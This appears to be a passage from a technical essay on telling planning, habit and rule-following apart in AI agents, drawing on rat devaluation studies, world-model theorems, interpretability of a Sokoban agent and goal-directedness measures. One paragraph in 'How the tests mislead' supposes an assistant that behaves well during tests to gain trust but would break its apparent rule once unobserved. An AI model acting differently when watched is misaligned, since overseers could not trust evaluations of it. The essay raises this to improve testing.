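It can also mean that the animal has not yet taken in the new value. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for a sugar solution. Half of the rats got the injection straight after drinking the sugar, and half got it six hours later, too late to connect the two. The next day, the first group performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often. That result alone does not show that the first action was a habit. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again before the test, and so could find out that they no longer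 liked it, cut back on the first action too.

Psychologists disagree about how generally animals need this experience, and the robust effect on the last action in the sequence may not come from planning either. Balleine and colleagues attribute it to a Pavlovian process in which signals close to the reward directly affect how eagerly the animal responds. So the modeller needs separate evidence that the assistant has registered the news. If it has stopped reserving disk space for the new database but still rechecks the tables, habit or a rule is a much better explanation than ignorance.

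### When control passes from planning to habit

A modeller could use a theory of when habits take over to decide where to look for them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that the brain estimates the value of an action in two ways. It can search forward through the likely consequences, one step at a time, or look up a *cached value*, a stored number for the long-run reward the action has tended to bring. The cached value doesn't record what the reward was. If the reward is a food pellet that becomes disgusting, the search gives a lower value at once, but the cached value stays the same until the animal acts again and is disappointed.

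Each method has its own source of error. Forward search makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact can change the value of every action that leads to it. But search takes effort, and Daw and colleagues assume that each extra step adds some noise. Looking up a cached value is easy, but new experience changes the cached values of early actions only slowly. In their theory, the brain tracks the variance of both estimates and uses the estimate with the smaller variance. If search puts the value of pressing the lever at 0.6 with a variance of 0.03, and the cached value is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, the brain uses 0.8. It would also use a cached value of 0.4 with the same variance.

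Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Early in training, search gave more certain estimates of the value of both actions. Later, the cache gave the more certain estimate for pressing the lever, which was one step further from the food, and devaluing the food no longer affected pressing. Search still controlled going to the tray. In a version with two actions that earned two different foods, the rat's experience was divided between them, and search still controlled both steps even after long training.

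Daw and colleagues set out to explain the broad pattern of behaviour in real rats, and their simulations match it. They did not try to fit exact response rates, and they call the evidence about closeness to the reward less persuasive than the rest. Brain lesions give the theory independent support. Damage to one set of areas makes even moderately trained rats ignore devaluation, and damage to the dopamine supply of another keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to it. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted people's choices away from planning.

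The theory shows why a single period may contain both habit and planning, though an AI system need not choose between two controllers in this way. In the simulated rat, habit controls the lever press and planning controls the walk to the tray a moment later. An assistant might start a recheck out of habit and then plan how to repair what it finds. The modeller should test the two actions separately before assigning the whole afternoon to one kind of period.

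On this theory, habit and planning also serve the same ends. A cached value records what has worked, so a habit usually produces the action a planner would have chosen, at least until something changes. In the first four weeks, when the company wanted the database, someone who treated the assistant as a maximiser would have predicted all eleven rechecks correctly, even if every one was a habit. The model fails only after the outcome loses its value. While such a change is unlikely, the modeller may not need to know which controller is at work.

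### Repetition is a poor guide to habit

Eleven identical responses, or even a thousand, don't show that a habit has formed. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 food rewards, the rats still pressed less once the food had lost its value, so pressing was still goal-directed. In experiments without such a tone, about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit. The difference depended on whether reward was certain. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but remained goal-directed when only half of them did. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing when its result no longer surprises them. A very conspicuous cue, the lever itself sliding into the box, produced habits even with uncertain rewards.

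Other studies support this. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats according to the number of presses and found that goal-directed control survived long training and even seemed to grow. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to create habits in people through extra practice. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and watched whether students still pressed the pedal for that side. The longer training did not produce stronger habits. These experiments show that repetition in a laboratory does not reliably produce habits, but not that people rarely form them,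 since 33 trials is very little practice compared with a real habit such as locking the front door.

Bouton reports that a habit weakens when rats move to a different box, and the test of changing the cues relies on this effect. But a change of surroundings can also restore goal-directed control of a behaviour that had become habitual. An assistant that reads about a fault in an email may start to think about it only because the cue is new, and recheck the tables as a planner would. The modeller then learns little about what it does when the familiar warning appears. It is safer to make each change in copies that have not been through another test.

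### What success at many goals implies

Tests on a single routine do not show what else the system could do. If it can reach many different goals in the same surroundings, it must have learned something about how those surroundings work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turn this intuition into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given any state and action. Other researchers use the term much more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models.

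The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as an input and acts without randomness. A goal can have several parts that the agent must complete in order, and the number of parts is its *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues do not require the agent to have coherent preferences.

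Under these assumptions, an observer can recover a world model from the agent's choices alone. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ the recovered estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible ways of succeeding, and these choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a copying command crashes 30% of the time and will run ten times. The assistant must first press one of two buttons. With the left button it succeeds if there are at most $k$ crashes, and with the right button if there are more. It should press the right button when $k$ is 2, because more than two crashes have a 62% chance, and the left when $k$ is 3, because three or fewer have a 65% chance. An observer who sees it switch between 2 and 3 can infer a crash rate of around 30%. A hundred runs instead of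 ten would give a much more precise estimate.

Greater depth therefore makes the estimate much more accurate. For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the estimate can be off by up to 0.22 at depth 11 but only 0.07 at depth 101. Even if $\delta$ is 0.5, the maximum error at depth 101 is 0.09. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to their probability. If a crash has a probability of 0.001, then at depth 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1 the estimate can still be off by about 0.005, five times the true figure, so a very competent assistant could fail to model the crash as possible.

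At depth 1 the denominator is zero, so the bound disappears. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could recover a world model from the behaviour of an agent that looks only one step ahead, because such an agent can act optimally without one. Suppose the agent cares only about the state immediately after its action, and all its actions have the same effects. Whatever it does is then optimal, whether the next state it wants has a probability of 1% or 99%, so its choices can't be used to infer that probability.

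Real agents usually fail completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about $\delta$. Richens and colleagues tested agents that had learned from random wandering in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. The world was small and fully visible, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for settings such as a company's computer system. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to partly visible worlds.

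The theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, but its main limitation for the modeller is that it doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. A huge lookup table with a good action for every state and goal would contain the same information. So the theorem can't settle whether the assistant planned its latest recheck, but it can help to rule out ignorance. If the assistant's choices across many goals show that it knows what damaged tables lead to, then an inability to foresee the consequences isn't why it keeps rechecking for an abandoned database.

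To use the method, the modeller also needs to know the agent's goal, which is often what they are trying to find out. An assistant with an absolute rule against restarting a server would fail at every goal that requires a restart, however well it understood servers. The proof needs only $n$ suitable goals, though, so the modeller can look for a set that the rule doesn't affect.

### Finding a plan inside a network

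Researchers with access to the network itself can check whether it contains a plan and whether changing that plan changes the behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious, so it helps to look ahead. The agent is a recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, and it learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

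Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would contain two facts about each square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's activations. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, their outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

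All of this could still have been a by-product of some other way of choosing moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plan without changing the board. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. By default it took the short one. They then altered its activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never", and nudged it towards the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the network's last layer, this happened in 98.8% of cases for walking and 80.6% for pushing, against 27.8% and 4.1% for changes of similar size in directions taken from untrained probes. The weakest result, for pushing in the first layer, was 56.2% against 31.5%. Results varied widely between sets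 of untrained probes, but the gap in the last layer is large for both kinds of level.

At about the stage in training when the probes could decode its plans well, the agent also began to solve extra levels if given time to think. In further examples, the agent changed its route when walls appeared or vanished in the middle of a level, much as a planner should.

Researchers call agents like this one "model-free", the same label they use for cached values, so you can't tell from the label whether an agent plans. The evidence comes mainly from one small game whose rules never change, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment. Their method could in principle also identify the periods run by planning, which would be those in which altering the plan changes the agent's moves.

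### How the tests mislead

A planner can give itself a habit on purpose. Suppose that in the first week the assistant compared several ways of dealing with warnings, decided that a full recheck was worth the time, and wrote in its notes, "After any warning, recheck everything." In the fifth week it follows the note without reconsidering it. When the company abandons the database, the assistant keeps rechecking, and the modeller correctly concludes that it isn't planning at that moment. But if the assistant reviews its notes every Monday, it will delete the instruction the following week, so the modeller should repeat the test after the next review. An assistant that learned the same habit in training may have no review, and could go on rechecking abandoned databases indefinitely. Even a good planner may keep an outdated habit for a while, since reconsidering it at every warning could take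 longer than the rechecks.

An assistant that is unable to do something can look as if it is following an absolute rule. If it never restarts the server, however much the project would gain, it may lack permission or not know the command. The modeller can check by taking a copy that has no outstanding promise and asking it to restart the same server. If that copy does so without trouble, incapacity is no longer a plausible explanation for why the other copies don't.

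A failure of planning can also look like a habit. De Wit and colleagues point out that people who ignore devaluation may have weak goal-directed control but ordinary habits. *Hierarchical Action Control* makes a similar objection to the evidence from lesions, since a damaged animal may fail to recall what it learned or to act on it. One way to check for this in the assistant is to give some copies more time to reason after they hear about the database. If those copies stop rechecking and the others don't, the others may have lacked the time to work out what the news meant.

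The assistant may also suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a recheck lowers its utility by 0.1 but prevents a loss of 1 if the company still wants the database. If the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the announcement is false, a recheck prevents an average loss of 0.2, so it keeps rechecking. The modeller would mistake this planning for habit. Mistaking planning for an absolute rule is more worrying. An assistant that wants to go on running migrations may leave the server up throughout a test, whatever the apparent stakes, because it expects people to trust it more afterwards. It would seem to have a rule against ever restarting the server, but might restart it the first time it thought nobody was checking.

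An assistant is less likely to mistake a real change for a test. When a company abandons a project, the modeller can compare what the assistant did just before and just after it learned of the decision. These cases are few, and other things usually change at the same time. Reading the plan from the network, as Bush and colleagues did, depends less on how the assistant chooses to behave. But somebody must first guess which facts the plan contains, which is far easier for a board of 64 squares than for a company's records.

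## Compare the rival models without fitting the periods to the data

Experiments on copies can show what governs a particular period, but the modeller still has to choose a model for the whole run. The assistant might be a planner throughout, a rule-follower throughout, or a planner in some periods and a rule-follower in others. The third model includes the other two as special cases. If the modeller chooses the periods after reading the log, this part-time model will therefore fit at least as well as the others, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

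Researchers have proposed several measures of how well a maximiser model fits a system. A modeller can apply them to a single period or a whole run, but none of them automatically corrects for choosing the periods to fit the data.

### Looking for contradictions

Wentworth suggested the simplest measure in his exchange with Ngo. For a free period in which the modeller can read the agent's stored values, it is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation without its payoff term:

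$$\text{gap}(s,t)=\Big|V(s,t)-\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',t+1)\Big|.$$

On the night before the last, the assistant's two actions had continuation values of 8 and 7. If it had stored a value of 8.5 for that night, the gap between the stored value and the higher continuation value would be 0.5. That gap is large if all the stored values lie within a range of 1, but negligible if they range over hundreds. As with the toy theorem, the modeller has to rule out stored values that are all the same, because they leave no gaps.

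Wentworth also proposed two versions for observers who know less. An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can check whether any probabilities would close the gaps. This version is much weaker, because if the next turn's values run from 4 to 9 and any state might follow any other, some probabilities will produce any current value between 4 and 9, and only a value outside that range fails. An observer who knows the policy but has no stored values can check whether any non-constant values are consistent with the policy, as in the toy coherence theorem, but a single run rarely shows enough choices for this.

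In each version, the modeller learns whether the maximiser model contradicts itself. That doesn't show whether it predicts any better than a rival.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose measures based on how many reward functions a policy serves well. In the basic version, which Xu and other collaborators worked out in 2024, one compares two ways of drawing a policy $\pi$ at random. The first is to draw a random reward function and then pick one of its optimal policies. The second is to pick an action at random for every state. The measure is

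$$R(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policies})}.$$

The world of three snacks and two turns is small enough to calculate the ratio exactly. Suppose only the final snack matters. Random utilities almost never tie, so one snack is best, and an optimal policy takes it on the second turn whatever the agent is holding. It can do anything on the first turn. This gives 3 × 27 = 81 optimal policies. Each has a probability of 1/81 under random rewards and 1/729 under random policies, so its ratio is 9. The other 648 policies have a ratio of zero. The ratio is a stricter test than the theorem, which rules out only 162 of these. The remaining 486 are optimal only if two snacks tie for best.

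Xu and collaborators attached rewards to transitions, which makes every policy optimal for some reward function. The ratio is therefore never zero, but it can still be higher for some policies than for others.

In larger worlds nobody can count the policies. With 10 states and 4 actions there are already 4¹⁰, or about a million. Xu and collaborators therefore estimated the ratio with a classifier. They mixed equal numbers of policies from the two sources and trained the classifier to tell which source each came from. If it gives a probability $p$ that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' theorem yields

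$$R(\pi)=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A perfect classifier in the snack world would give the 81 optimal policies a probability of 0.9, and 0.9/0.1 is 9.

Their main experiment used random deterministic worlds with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, in which the agent could always stay where it was. They computed optimal policies for half of the worlds, using random rewards on some of the transitions, and gave the other half random policies. They gave the classifiers summary features of each policy but not the rewards. The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stays permanently. The next was the number of onward routes from the states it visits, followed by how long it takes to settle into a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

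These results are plausible, since a policy that pursues a distant reward has to keep moving until it gets there. But they also show that a high score may mean only that a policy resembles optimal policies in small random worlds. A follow-up experiment used Taxi, a simple game in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger. Encouragingly, the classifiers gave good policies lower scores after the experimenters altered 70 or 80 actions to trap the driver in loops. However, scores began to fall for agents trained for more than about 10,000 rounds, although more training should hardly have made them less goal-directed. The policies used to train the classifiers had been trained for only 1,000 rounds each. The method also needs a whole policy as input, which for a language model whose state is the text so far means its response to every possible text.

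### Scoring the predictions of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure prediction directly. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, starts from a utility function $U$ and a family of agents that pursue it with different degrees of competence. Each agent in the family is as random as it can be given how much utility it achieves. In a Markov decision process, such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value when the agent's later choices are random in the same way. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. The score is

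$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A_t|}\Big],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the agent with competence $\beta$ and $|A_t|$ is the number of available actions. It is the improvement over random guessing that the best-fitting member of the family achieves.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best $\beta$ gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ compensates.

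The score can be misleading in a near-term period. Because $\beta$ can be negative, an agent that always takes the worst action for a goal scores as highly as one that always takes the best. On the Wednesday of the promise, the assistant reliably waits, although restarting the server would be better for the project. On that choice alone, it scores the full bit for goal-directedness towards the project. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, in which any policy that does worse than random has a negative score. A modeller who looks at periods separately should use that version.

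One of their theorems supports looking at periods separately. Suppose an agent's decisions affect the final outcome only through an intermediate state. If the modeller can try any utility function over either, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the final outcome. So if an assistant's work this week affects next month's deadline only through the state of the project on Friday, the assistant must look at least as goal-directed towards Friday's state as towards the deadline. The reverse doesn't hold, so a high score for Friday isn't evidence of a goal for next month.

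They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent heads for a goal square along the edge of a cliff. As they made the agent's policy more random, the score fell towards zero. It also fell for an optimal agent when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When they searched over many utility functions instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

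MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so logs alone aren't enough. The modeller also has to choose which variables to score the policy on. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when those variables are its own actions, and MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. The score covers only the situations the agent meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores if that move takes them to different places.

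Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problems are more fundamental. They imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. MEG is zero there, but no behaviour could score higher, so the score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The same is true of any period when nothing the assistant does can affect the project, so the modeller should leave such a period unclassified. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. The enlarged goal in the cliff world illustrates this problem, because the agent's behaviour fits the narrower goal better than the one it was optimising. Finally, they argue that the calculation becomes intractable once several agents respond to one another, as the assistant and its colleague do.

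They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who wants to predict the assistant can accept this, since they want to know how well the model fits, but they have to state which goals, variables and rival models the score depends on.

Two other works help distinguish an agent that isn't pursuing a goal from one that is bad at pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score highly if it makes full use of its poor measurements. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*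 (2026) shows why this matters when dividing a run into periods. In grid worlds, an agent chose the right action less often when it was further from its goal, at least up to a distance of 20 steps. Larger grids and more obstacles also made it less accurate, and once the analysis controlled for these, distance mattered only in the larger grids. A modeller who saw only that accuracy was lower far from the goal might conclude that some habit governed the early part of each run, when that part was simply harder.

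### Agents against devices

The measures so far give a maximiser model a score without naming a serious rival. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do name one. They call a system a *device* if one describes it by how it reacts to its inputs, and an *agent* if one describes it by the goal it pursues. For each description they average the probability of the observed actions over many possible devices or agents. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the two averages and both descriptions start out equally likely, then

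$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Averaging penalises a class of models that could have fitted almost any behaviour, because such a class spreads its probability over many possible behaviours and so assigns little to the one that occurred.

They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents try to reach one of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes. The devices react to the cell in front of them and their own last move. There are 24 combinations of cell and last move, which allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agents' average was about 940 times the devices'. When it ran in circles, the devices' average was much higher.

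One of their cases is close to the part-time model. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The log of the average probability, in bits, was −93 for devices and −133 for agents with a single goal, so the device description did better by 40 bits. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ after step $t$, and averaged over all the possible switching times. The figure for agents rose to −44, so the agent description did better by 49 bits, even though this averaging penalises the model for its extra flexibility.

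In Orseau and colleagues' comparison, though, a system is either an agent or a device for the whole trajectory. A part-time model would need to switch between the two descriptions, which they didn't try. The modeller also has to supply the lists of goals and reactions, as well as a model of the environment. The more probable description may still be a poor model. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, they found a 92% probability that it was a device. But the devices' average was −204 bits and the agents' −208, while guessing each of the four moves with a probability of one quarter gives −200. Both descriptions did worse than guessing, so any comparison should include a random model. A high probability for agents also doesn't identify a particular goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of regarding a system as an agent, points out that there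 are generally many ways to regard a system as one.

### What it costs to choose the periods

The logarithm to base 2 of the probability that a model gave to the observed actions makes it possible to put a price on choosing the periods. A model that gives an action a probability of one half loses one bit, and one that gives it a quarter loses two. Suppose the assistant makes 20 decisions. The first six are free, a promise restricts the next eight, and the last six are free again. The planner model gives the observed action a probability of 0.9 at each free decision, but only 0.2 while the promise applies. The rule model gives 0.6 and 0.95. Then

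$$\begin{aligned}
\text{planner throughout:}\quad&12\log_2 0.9+8\log_2 0.2\approx-20.4\\
\text{rule throughout:}\quad&12\log_2 0.6+8\log_2 0.95\approx-9.4\\
\text{split:}\quad&12\log_2 0.9+8\log_2 0.95\approx-2.4
\end{aligned}$$

The split model seems better than the rule model by 7 bits, which means it makes the observed actions about 130 times as probable. But if the modeller chose the two switch points after seeing the log, the split model's score should also include the bits needed to specify them. Twenty decisions have 19 gaps between them, so there are 171 ways to choose two gaps, and specifying which two takes $\log_2 171$, or about 7.4 bits. This lowers the split model's total to −9.8, slightly below the rule model's.

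| Model | 20 decisions | 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner throughout | −20.4 | −40.8 |
| Rule throughout | −9.4 | −18.9 |
| Split, switch points chosen afterwards | −9.8 | −14.4 |
| Split, switch points fixed beforehand | −2.4 | −4.8 |

With 40 decisions in the same proportions, the split model wins by about 4.5 bits, even after counting the bits needed to state its two switch points. Its advantage before counting those bits has doubled, while their number has risen only from 7.4 to 9.5. At this rate, the split model is ahead with 25 decisions. If the modeller fixed the periods beforehand, the switch points add no bits, and the split model wins without needing more decisions.

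The split model loses narrowly at 20 decisions only because it is penalised for specifying exact switch points. A modeller who claims only that there were two switches somewhere can average over all 171 possible pairs of switch points, much as Orseau and colleagues do. Many of these pairs fit nearly as well as the best one, because starting the rule period one decision early worsens the fit only slightly. The split model then scores about −6.7 bits, which is 2.8 bits better than the rule model and gives odds of roughly seven to one in its favour. That is modest evidence for a part-time model of some kind, and much weaker than the 130 to one from the uncorrected fit.

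Without a limit on the number of switches, the part-time model can become impossible to refute. Suppose the assistant has two options at every decision, and the planner model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the rule model gives 0.9 to the other. If the assistant chooses by tossing a coin, the modeller can still call each decision free when it matches the planner and rule-governed when it matches the rule. The part-time model then gives every action a probability of 0.9, so its log-likelihood over 20 decisions is about −3 bits, against −20 for the correct model, the coin. But there are 2²⁰ ways to label 20 decisions, so specifying the labels takes 20 bits. Subtracting these lowers the part-time model's score to about −23, which is worse than the coin model's −20.

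The other measures have the same weakness. If each period can have its own utility function and its own $\beta$, cutting a run in two can't lower the total MEG score, because the modeller can reuse the original function and $\beta$ for both halves. Shorter periods also contain fewer choices that could contradict one another. So a modeller who tries every division and reports the best-scoring one has learned very little about the system.

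### Predicting runs that played no part in the fit

Scientists who study animals have a similar problem, because an animal's strategy can change in the middle of a session and the animal can't report when. They usually fit models with different numbers of hidden states and score each one on held-out data. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* does this for mice, holding out whole sessions. A four-state model predicted those sessions much better than a one-state model. The researchers preferred four states to five because four came close to the best score and was easier to interpret. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter.

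Holding data back works only if the model identifies the current period before it is given the action it has to predict. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. Its method infers several reward functions from behaviour and uses a small neural network to estimate which one the agent is pursuing at each step. Applied to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze in the dark, the method found a water-seeking mode, a homing mode and an exploring mode. Its average log-likelihood on held-out stretches was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method.

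In these runs, however, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse has just taken, so the network can choose a goal that makes that action likely. With one goal for each of the maze's four actions, it could in principle explain every action in any run, including runs it wasn't trained on. If the held-out score uses goals chosen this way, as it seems to, then some of the improvement comes from fitting goals to known actions rather than from prediction. This may also help explain why the score keeps rising as the number of goals grows, from −0.87 with one goal to −0.52 with six. On recordings of a robot arm, it rises from −2.52 to −0.82. Sheng and colleagues say that with too many goals, the segments become too brief to name.

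Their artificial test is more convincing because they knew the true answer. A simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid walks towards a goal but may give up after running into barriers. The chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points with each barrier it hits, up to 90%. The method's estimate of the current goal followed the hidden count of barriers hit and changed sharply after repeated collisions. A trigger can therefore depend on a history of events, as long as they come before the action.

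For the assistant, the modeller can write down a trigger before looking at the runs. A rule period might begin when a promise is outstanding and the best next step for the project would break it, and end when the promise expires or the colleague releases the assistant from it. Someone who knows the project's state can check both conditions before the assistant acts. "The assistant passes up a useful step" would not work as a trigger, because it includes the behaviour the model is supposed to predict.

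A trigger also takes far fewer bits to specify than a list of switch points. Over ten runs like the one in the example, the split model scores −24 bits and the rule model −94, before any bits are subtracted for specifying the periods. Stating two switch points for every run takes 74 bits, which lowers the split model's score to −98. If the modeller instead picks one trigger from a list of 16 written beforehand, that takes 4 bits once for all ten runs, and the score is −28.

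The modeller then estimates the probabilities, such as the 0.9 and the 0.95, from some of the runs and uses them to predict the rest. No model should give any possible action a probability of zero, even if it contains an absolute rule, because one slip or one faulty log entry would then make its score infinitely bad. With a probability of 0.01, the same slip worsens the score by 6.6 bits. Dividing the total by the number of decisions, as *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics* does for choices between left and right, makes runs of different lengths comparable. It also helps to compare the models on each run separately, because decisions within a run depend on each other. A lead of 70 bits therefore means more if the split model scored better in nearly all of ten runs than if the lead came from a single unusual run.

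A trigger can be slightly wrong and still be useful. In the example, each free decision that the split model wrongly assigns to the rule reduces its 7-bit lead by about 0.6 bits, and each rule-governed decision that it assigns to the planner reduces it by about 2.2. If the trigger fires two decisions late, the lead falls to 2.5 bits, and if it fires four decisions late, the lead is gone. Firing two decisions early takes only 1.2 bits off the lead. With these numbers, a modeller who is unsure when a promise starts to matter should start the rule period early.

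Another rival worth including, besides the planner and the rule-follower, is a fixed blend, which mixes their predictions in the same proportions at every decision. In the example, no such blend does better than the rule model alone, so the split model's whole lead comes from switching at the right times. A modeller can check this on real runs by moving the rule periods to random times. If the split model predicts just as well afterwards, the trigger did not improve its predictions.

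A stronger rival is a single planner that values both the project and keeping promises. It needs no periods, because a large enough penalty for breaking a promise produces the switch. If it predicts the held-out runs as well as the split model does, the modeller gains little from using periods, except that they can apply the simpler planner model whenever no promise is at stake. Telling the two apart requires runs with unusually high stakes. The held-out runs should also differ from the fitted ones in the ways that matter for the intended use. For example, thirty migrations for the same relaxed colleague are weak evidence about a migration for a strict one. Runs in which somebody deliberately changed a condition are especially informative.

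If the split model does worse than a rival on the held-out runs, the modeller will probably look through those runs for a better trigger, and may well find one. That trigger then needs to be tested on new runs, because the modeller used the old ones to choose it.

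## What long runs of language-model agents show

Researchers have tested language-model agents on many long tasks, and a modeller can use the results to decide what to expect from a new system. But hardly any of these researchers tried to divide a run into periods, so the modeller has to work out what each result is evidence of. An assistant may switch within a run, planning for the migration until Wednesday and then obeying a rule. Its runs may differ, so that one copy finishes the migration and another, starting from the same state, wrecks it. Or it may fail because it can't write the copying script. A part-time model describes switching within a run, but variation between runs and lack of ability can look much the same in a log.

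### Success on long tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it did not regard the figures in its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

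A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* treats the horizon as a benchmark of coherence over longer and longer spans, and finds it ridiculous that agents might become less coherent as they improve. The commenter has a point, because an agent that kept changing its mind would rarely finish a day's work. But METR measures whether agents succeed, not what governed each action. An agent can finish a long task without much planning by following a careful routine, such as running the tests after every edit. And if the assistant kept its promise until Friday and so missed its deadline, a success rate would count that as a failure, even though the part-time model predicted it exactly.

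### Different outcomes from the same start

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured variation between runs. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and variance is the scatter of its attempts around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It doesn't measure whether the model maximises one utility function, and a high score can reflect something harmless.

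In the coding tasks, agents tried to fix faults in real software, and Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose an agent passes a given test with probability $p$, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, which add up to $1-p$. Error-incoherence is the share of this total due to variance, which is $p$, so an agent that passes the test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%. Over many tests, the score is an average of the pass rates that gives most weight to the tests the agent fails most often.

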